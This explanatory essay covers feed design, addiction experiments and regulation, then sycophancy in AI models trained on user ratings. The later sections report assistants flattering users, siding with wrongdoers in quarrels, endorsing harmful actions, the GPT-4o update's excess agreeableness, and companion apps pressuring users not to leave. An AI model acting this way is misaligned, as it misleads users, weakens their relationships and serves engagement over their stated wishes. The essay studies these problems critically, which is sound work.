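People can also tell a system what they want. Language models can interpret a request such as "more science, fewer video games" and compare it with descriptions of the available items. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is one proposal for doing this. The user has to come up with the instruction, and the company has to pay for a model to interpret it and describe the available items. Mistakes usually come from instructions that are too vague or out of date. For example, someone who asked for less politics in January may want election results in November.

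Many platforms already have simpler controls, such as "show more" and "not interested" buttons, but few people use them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains why, drawing on earlier research that includes *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). People overlook or forget settings outside the feed. They can't easily see whether pressing a button has done anything, and they have to express a general wish by reacting to one video after another. Platforms also place surveys in their feeds, but these are usually too sparse and too general to show what one person wants.

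Barua and colleagues built a browser extension, also called Compass, that prompts people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. A user writes what she wants to see more of or avoid, and a language model turns this into an editable list of topics. When it's unclear whether a video fits, the extension prompts her to say. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create a preference against such clips.

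Compass also acts on what she says. It removes videos she wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she asked for, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. When that doesn't work quickly enough, it puts matching videos straight into the feed. The extension turns her stated preferences into false revealed preferences because YouTube's algorithm responds to behaviour, whereas a platform could use her instructions directly.

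Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, asking them to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used the full version. The other seven used a version that let them write the same preferences, but they had to remember to update them and press a button whenever they wanted the feed adjusted again.

| Average per participant | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
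| Share of videos matching what they asked to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants rarely used the manual version's controls, even though researchers were paying them to take part in a study of those controls. They pressed the button fewer than two times on average, and one forgot that the system existed. Compass users made most of their changes without leaving the feed, and rated the extension as easy to use as the manual version.

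The increase in matching videos is partly built in, because Compass searched for them and inserted them. The viewing times are more informative. The videos that Compass users had asked for made up a slightly larger share of their viewing time than of their feed, so users were not just requesting videos and then skipping them. But people knew that researchers were studying them, and ten days is too short to show whether the behavior would last.

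There is less evidence that Compass users were better off. They gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but neither difference was statistically significant in such a small sample. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. The researchers recruited participants from a university population through personal connections and word of mouth.

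The extension also misinterpreted some requests. One participant said that it matched videos to the wrong preferences at first but improved after two or three sessions. In a separate test on 408 pairs of preferences and videos that participants had labelled, expanding a short preference into a longer list of topics made the matching less accurate. Barua and colleagues kept the lists because users could read and correct them. This is reasonable if the aim is to follow considered preferences, since people can't endorse or reject an interpretation they never see.

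However, written preferences aren't necessarily considered ones. Participants mostly reacted to what was on the screen or happening in their lives, asking for Beatles history, New York restaurants or the Champions League. They wrote much less about how varied they wanted their feeds to be or about watching compulsively. A feed could show someone exactly the football she asked for and still keep her watching until two in the morning.

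## Breaks, time limits and rules on addictive design

Someone whose feed shows exactly the football she asked for may still want help to stop watching it. Platforms can make stopping easier or harder without changing the ranking. Autoplay starts the next video unless she intervenes, endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, and notifications prompt her to return after she has left. Breaks, time limits and short delays make it easier to stop. Designers and lawmakers choosing among these features need some idea of how much viewing people would give up if stopping were easier. An experiment in 2020 tried to measure this.

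### Payments and limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) treats addiction as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, as in Becker and Murphy's model. A self-control problem means that she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. A habit can exist without a self-control problem. For example, someone who practises the piano every day may have a strong habit and no wish to break it.

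The study recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed a tracker that recorded which app was open, but not what they were looking at in it. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

The researchers randomised two treatments independently. They offered a quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. The bonus was worth about $2.50 per hour saved. This group learned of it three weeks before it began. The researchers also let 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, but most people could "snooze" a limit to get more time, some immediately and others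 after a delay of up to 20 minutes.

The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This lasting effect is a sign of habit formation, but about two thirds of the reduction disappeared as soon as the payments stopped.

The researchers offered no money for setting limits, yet 89% of those who could set them chose at least one that would have restricted their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% still had such limits. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have little reason to do. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone, where people had been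 less likely to set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### From minutes to a share of use

What remains of the bonus's effect after the payments end measures habit. What the limits remove measures weak self-control, because people chose them in advance. To combine the two, Allcott and colleagues use a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit, s. If x is a person's use in one three-week period, the stock in the next period is

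sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where ρ is the share that carries over. The rate at which the bonus's effect wore off gives a ρ of about 0.3. The size of what was left implies that each extra minute of stock raises use by about 1.15 minutes.

The model also includes temptation. When a person decides whether to use the apps, she acts as if each hour on them were worth γ dollars more than she had thought beforehand. The limits at first reduced use by 24 minutes a day, and $2.50 an hour reduced it by 56 minutes. A charge of about $1.09 an hour would therefore have had the same effect as the limits, so γ is about $1.09.

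In the long run, removing temptation would also weaken the habit. If someone permanently used the apps for one minute less, her stock would settle ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43 minutes, lower. That would reduce her use by another 0.49 minutes, which would lower the stock again, and so on. The total reduction is

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is the source of the paper's main estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

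Only about half of the 48 minutes comes directly from the experiment. The rest depends on the model, which predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. The figure could also be too low, because they assume that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could snooze them. Most of their alternative estimates are higher. The figure also includes time in web browsers, which made up more than a quarter of the recorded time and which few people would call social media.

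The experiment also tested how far people look ahead. A rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense would have cut down before the bonus began, to make the later reduction easier. In the model, someone who took full account of habit would have cut down by 16 minutes a day during this period. Participants cut down by only 2 minutes in the second half of the notice period, which could be chance. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep affecting them after it ended, so they seem to have understood their habits without acting on that knowledge.

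Participants also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just reminded them of their past use. Allcott and colleagues calculate from this that people underestimate temptation by about a quarter. The model of an impulsive and a deliberate self is therefore somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that people correctly foresee what a visit is worth to them.

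### Who benefits, and for how long

People differ widely from this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. A strict limit for everyone would greatly help some people but only annoy others.

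The benefits to well-being were small. People with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended, but their overall well-being did not clearly improve. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment detectably changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. In a more recent experiment, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. Giving up a platform altogether therefore did not help much more than using it less.

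The monetary loss from overuse is also modest. Allcott and colleagues put it at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. These calculations are rough, but they suggest that a rule that reduced overuse by making a platform much less useful could easily do more harm than good.

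Only 5% of the people surveyed at the start of the experiment already used an app to limit their phone use. Most phones have such a tool, but it is often deep in the settings. The experiment's surveys guided people in setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the same tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

The tools built into phones also tend to let people override a limit immediately. But if nobody can override a limit, a person who urgently needs a blocked app may abandon the limiting tool. A compromise is to make people wait, perhaps two minutes, before continuing. If temptation fades quickly, they will decide more calmly after the wait, and they can still continue if they have a good reason. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen similarly add a pause before another app opens.

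Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait before extending a time limit. Some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Their 2026 brief describes this comparison but gives no results, so it does not show how much delay is enough.

### When a break helps

A suggested break makes stopping easier for someone who has not set a limit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as a feed item with low moreishness, low value and high span. The break gives the impulsive self little to react to, so the deliberate self will probably get a chance to leave. Adding breaks lowers the feed's average moreishness, but also its average value.

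Kleinberg and colleagues describe this trade-off without numbers, so the table applies their formulas to two example feeds. The moreish feed has a moreishness (p) of 0.9 and the mild one has a p of 0.1. Both have a span (q) of 0.8 and a value (v) of 3, and the person's time is worth 1 per item elsewhere. Suppose that a break has a p of 0, a q of 0.95 and a v of 0, and takes as long as a video. Session lengths include the breaks.

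| Share of breaks | Moreish feed: items per session | Moreish feed: utility | Mild feed: items per session | Mild feed: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| A tenth | 9.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| A fifth | 8.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Two fifths | 8.3 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

On the moreish feed, if a fifth of the items are breaks, the average overrun falls from nine items to about 2.6. This reduction is worth far more to the user than the time she spends looking at breaks. On the mild feed, she hardly overruns even without breaks. Adding them uses up her time and occasionally ends her interest before she has seen everything she wanted. With these numbers, she loses nearly a fifth of her benefit, although Kleinberg and colleagues say that breaks may have little effect on such a feed. Breaks at this rate benefit her only if moreishness is above about 0.77.

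A company that judged the breaks by session length would misread both results. The breaks shorten sessions on the moreish feed, where they leave the user much better off, and lengthen them on the mild feed, where they leave her worse off.

The timing of a break also matters. On the moreish feed, only 18% of people who reach the second item have already had enough, compared with 77% of those who reach the tenth. A break after nine videos therefore reaches mostly people who would like to leave, while one near the start mostly interrupts people who want to stay. On the mild feed, the figure is about 3% even at the tenth item, so breaks would not be very useful there at any point.

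Breaks can also help a platform find out whether its content is moreish, which it probably is if many people leave as soon as a break appears. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if more users choose to add breaks to their feeds while the platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off.

Autoplay does the opposite of a break by removing the pause in which people would otherwise have to choose the next video. Notifications fit the model less easily, because they can prompt someone to open the app on impulse, before her deliberate self has decided whether a visit is worthwhile.

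### European proceedings

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not ban any of these features by name. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke these rules. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* lists the features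 at issue as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

The next case went beyond features that make it hard to stop and addressed the ranking itself. On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced the preliminary finding and said the ranking could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want, which would give stated preferences priority over revealed ones.

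All three findings are preliminary. The companies can respond, and they can avoid a fine by offering changes that satisfy the Commission. On 3 September, Eunews (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the companies had not yet offered anything satisfactory in the addictive design cases. By early November the Commission had not fined TikTok.

### An off switch

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The act would cover online shops, games and streaming services as well as social media. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes it as the first EU consumer law to deal directly with features designed to maximise engagement. It would let users turn off endless scrolling and video autoplay, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to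 curb manipulative online sales tactics*. The act is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the text. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published the day the act was proposed, welcomes many of its ideas but questions its scope and coherence.

Critics in the Parliament want these features off unless the user turns them on. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian member Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects that an off switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants platforms to get explicit consent before turning on addictive features. Another Belgian member, Liesbet Sommen, points out that the Kids Act proposed by the Commission in September already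 contains such a rule for children, and asks why it should not apply to adults.

Some evidence supports the critics. Few people in *Digital Addiction* had looked for a tool to limit their use, but most used one when a survey led them to it. The DSA already requires platforms to offer a feed without personalisation, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an unnamed official quoted in Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. That may be partly because people like personalised feeds, but users who have never thought about the setting have not made a considered choice either way.

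The same law might allow an off switch at the bottom of a menu or one that appears on the screen at the end of a long session, though the two would work differently. Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require regular prompts to set a limit, or a default limit that people can change or remove. A bill that US Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019 would have gone further, banning endless scroll and autoplay and setting a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media.

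### American laws and trials

American states have concentrated on minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to people under 18 without a parent's consent. California passed a law with the same basic restriction that year. Both laws regulate ranking as well as how easy it is to keep scrolling, so they could remove useful recommendations along with harmful ones. Relying on parents has some justification. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them, and so may have little interest in limiting their own use. But the participants in *Digital Addiction* were all adults, so the experiment can't show how well limits would work for children.

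Courts have also considered whether companies are liable for the design of their products. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first to reach trial among thousands of social media addiction cases. The verdict may make companies more cautious, but a single award of damages does not specify which features they should change.

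Meta has also reached an agreement with 48 states that had accused it of deliberately designing its platforms to addict adolescents. Eunews reports that 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had secured protections faster than the EU. The European Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission would not accept an agreement with "just one or two safety measures".

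### Speech, and one rule for every feed

NetChoice, a trade group that represents large platforms, has challenged California's law, arguing that choosing and ordering posts is speech protected by the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform can express itself through how it selects posts, but did not decide whether this applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior. It is harder to say what a company is expressing if its feed just returns more of whatever people watch. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law, but it did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default.

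Rules about features are easier to defend against free-speech objections if they apply regardless of content. But such rules treat a science channel like a gossip channel, and the two-selves model suggests that this is a mistake. Suppose autoplay halves the chance that the deliberate self gets to decide after each video. The average overrun then rises from about 0.1 items to 1.2 on a feed with a moreishness of 0.1, and from four items to nine on a feed with a moreishness of 0.8. Banning autoplay would help viewers of the second feed much more, while viewers of the first might miss the convenience. A law that banned autoplay only for gossip would fit the model better, but the government would have to decide which subjects people watch too much of, and the free-speech objection would be much stronger.

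Letting users decide avoids much of this conflict, as well as the charge of paternalism. A person could keep autoplay for music and turn it off for short videos, and the law would not have to classify either. But this works only for people who know they have a problem and get a convenient chance to act on it, which is why the argument over defaults matters.

Lawmakers who want to ban addictive features need a way to tell them from features people simply enjoy, since both lengthen sessions. Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether people would want the feature if they chose in advance. A platform could apply this test by asking people on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, then comparing their answers with what they do on Tuesday night. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction to guide lawmakers and courts.

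## Assistants trained on what users approve of

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's judgements of their answers, so they can go wrong in much the same way as a feed that learns from clicks. A thumbs-up, like a click, is a revealed preference. It shows that someone liked an answer seconds after reading it, but not whether the answer was right or whether acting on it helped them.

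### Learning from comparisons

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, they usually train it on comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

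P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a man asks an assistant about his business plan, and raters reward accuracy and flattery equally, so the reward r is the sum of the two.

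| Answer | Accuracy | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The flattering answer leads by 0.2, so raters prefer it about 55% of the time. Training can greatly amplify this small preference. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. If the assistant began by giving the two answers equally often and the penalty has strength β, training shifts the odds to e^(0.2/β) to one in favour of flattery. With a β of 0.1, the trained assistant gives the flattering answer 88% of the time.

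This can happen even when raters care less about flattery than about accuracy. In the example, the flattering answer wins as long as raters give flattery more than 60% of the weight they give accuracy. It does even better when raters can't fully check the answers. Raters who notice only half of the difference in accuracy prefer the flattering answer about 59% of the time.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval

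*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that real raters behave somewhat like those in the example. It found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers have since named training on preferences as the main cause of sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the three models' average score on each test, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

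| Test | After next-word training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Affirms the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of a model with a test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in agreeing and affirming came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Developers choose those examples, so Yang and colleagues hold developers more responsible for the increase than they hold the raters.

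This does not rule out training on approval as a cause of flattery. Developers often take example answers from existing assistants, which may have learned to flatter from people's ratings. A company with hundreds of millions of users can also train directly on their reactions, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

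OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to how the model used memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

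The business-plan example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward counts only accuracy, so the frank answer scores 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings still score them 1.0 and 1.2. The flattering answer gets the higher total once users' ratings carry more than 60% of the weight. If they start at 40%, adding either 10 or 15 percentage points leaves the frank answer ahead, but adding both raises the weight to 65% and puts the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

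The company's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. That test measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An update trained to win approval would probably do well on such measures, as the smart pantry would on a test of its predictions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

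Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block launches over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. Its account of the cause is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and gave no figures. It did not report retraining the model without the new reward, a test that would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

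### Advice about quarrels

An assistant can do more harm by siding with someone in a quarrel than by praising their poem, because a quarrel involves another person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

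Researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case. When the models took a clear position, they sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

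In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got approving replies differed from the others on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
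|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had already formed a view. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

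People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. They also trusted it more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement either, so making an assistant sound less friendly would probably not help.

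The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that an assistant may need to challenge people, not merely stop flattering them, to change how they see a conflict. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues noticed when designing their experiments that people often took neutral replies for approval.

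### What users penalise

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found only partial support for the idea that an assistant that flatters more gets higher ratings. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and also with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

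About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

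The ordinary assistant may already flatter as much as most people want, so its developer would gain little approval by adding more flattery and would lose approval by removing it. The accurate version may also have seemed less respectful because of how it phrased its disagreements, despite instructions to be respectful.

### Current models

An assistant that never changes its position would pass many sycophancy tests without being more honest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a team leader who thinks a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint. A good assistant keeps saying that the motive is unproven if she merely insists, but accepts her claim if she produces a message in which the colleague admits it. In both cases, it acknowledges her frustration. Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 such scenarios, in which a simulated user sends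 five messages and adapts to the assistant's replies, and had another model judge agreement and empathy separately.

In their tests, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in about 27% of conversations, Claude Fable 5.1 in 49%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. These figures overstate how often people encounter sycophancy in everyday use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and if only one made another model fail, they kept that one. A single overgenerous clause could also count as a failure.

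Figures from real use are lower. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, used an automatic classifier to study conversations from March and April 2026. It reports sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where an assistant has few facts to rely on. Anthropic was judging its own product, and its classifier may be more lenient than the one in *FIGS*.

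A newer model can be more sycophantic than its predecessor. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in the 2.0 generation to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was small, but a developer that tested only its latest model would not have known whether it had made progress or only reversed an earlier increase.

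### Companionship and dependence

Confiding in an assistant for weeks may change what people expect from their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most held 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

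Satisfaction seems to drop because users compare the people around them with the assistant. The sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the assistant as by those people, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. The effect is small, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was doing something unwise, where flattery matters most. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effect grows or people get used to the flattery and discount it.

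In a four-week trial in 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to talk about personal or other subjects. Fang and colleagues report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that the assigned conditions made little overall difference, but people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round.

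The makers of companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the companion said something that might keep the user from leaving, such as a reproach for going so soon or a hint that it had something to show them. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app.

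This resembles the overrun in the two-selves model, except that the user has just typed that she wants to go, so the developer does not have to infer her considered preference from the length of the session. A company that trained its companion on conversation length alone would still be rewarding it for ignoring her request.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover this kind of product. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to let people leave a companion without obstruction. A regulator can check the rule about leaving by saying goodbye to the companion and reading its reply. Dependence is much harder to establish, and a reminder after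 two hours comes too late for someone who wanted to stop after twenty minutes.

### Asking for better judgements

Developers could ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. A man whose assistant told him to stand firm against his sister might give the advice a thumbs-up that evening, then regret following it when she hasn't spoken to him for a month. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a quicker method, in which raters judged advice after seeing a simulated outcome. Assistants trained on these judgements served people's goals better than those trained on immediate ratings. But the outcome of a purchase is much easier to simulate than that of a family quarrel.

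Collecting ratings later may not be enough on its own. In the three-week trial, people continued to find the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. They gave these ratings right after each conversation, so repeated ratings did not make them consider what the advice had led to. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could fail for the same reason if the company only measures whether people are still pleased with the assistant.

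Developers could also tell raters to judge accuracy and ignore tone. In the business-plan example, this would work if it cut the weight on flattery from 1 to below 0.6. It should help most when raters can look up the answer. It is less promising for personal advice, since people in the quarrel experiments mistook agreement for objectivity, and a rater who hears only one side of a quarrel can't tell who was at fault.

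Better evidence supports instructing the assistant itself to put accuracy first. This made GPT-5.4-mini much harder to talk out of a correct answer, but less popular with users. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced sycophancy but made models worse at responding to people's feelings. A company that scored accuracy and empathy separately could at least see when a change improved one and worsened the other.

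Written principles give developers a standard that doesn't depend on what users like. But OpenAI's principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, and they made no difference because no launch test enforced them. Training to a principle has worked better. Anthropic created training data on personal guidance for Claude Opus 4.7. By the company's own measurement, the model's rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. But Pulipaka and colleagues cite research in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophantic models, and they don't consider any fix at the training stage established yet.

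Letting users choose the assistant's personality, as OpenAI proposed, would leave much of the flattery in place. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Yet in a separate survey, people said they valued emotional support and reassurance far more from those close to them than from an AI. Participants in the first study chose right after three short exchanges with each assistant about a problem of their own. Some might choose differently if asked beforehand which assistant they would want when about to make a mistake.

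## Advice for people who cannot check everything

Even an assistant that never flatters will sometimes be wrong, and the person asking often lacks the time or knowledge to tell when. Good reliance means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by having people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives two formulas for this, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

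AI reliance = (times she switches to the AI's right answer) ÷ (times she was wrong at first and the AI was right)

self-reliance = (times she keeps her right answer) ÷ (times she was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Someone who accepts every AI answer scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers still often treat appropriate reliance as simply taking the AI's advice, which would give this person a perfect score.

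Suppose that a loan officer and an AI each judge whether 100 applicants will repay.

| Officer's first answer | AI's answer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The officer alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. If her AI reliance is 60% and her self-reliance is 40%, she gets 60 + 12 + 4 = 76 right with the AI's help. That is more than the 70 she gets alone, but fewer than the 80 she would get by copying the AI every time.

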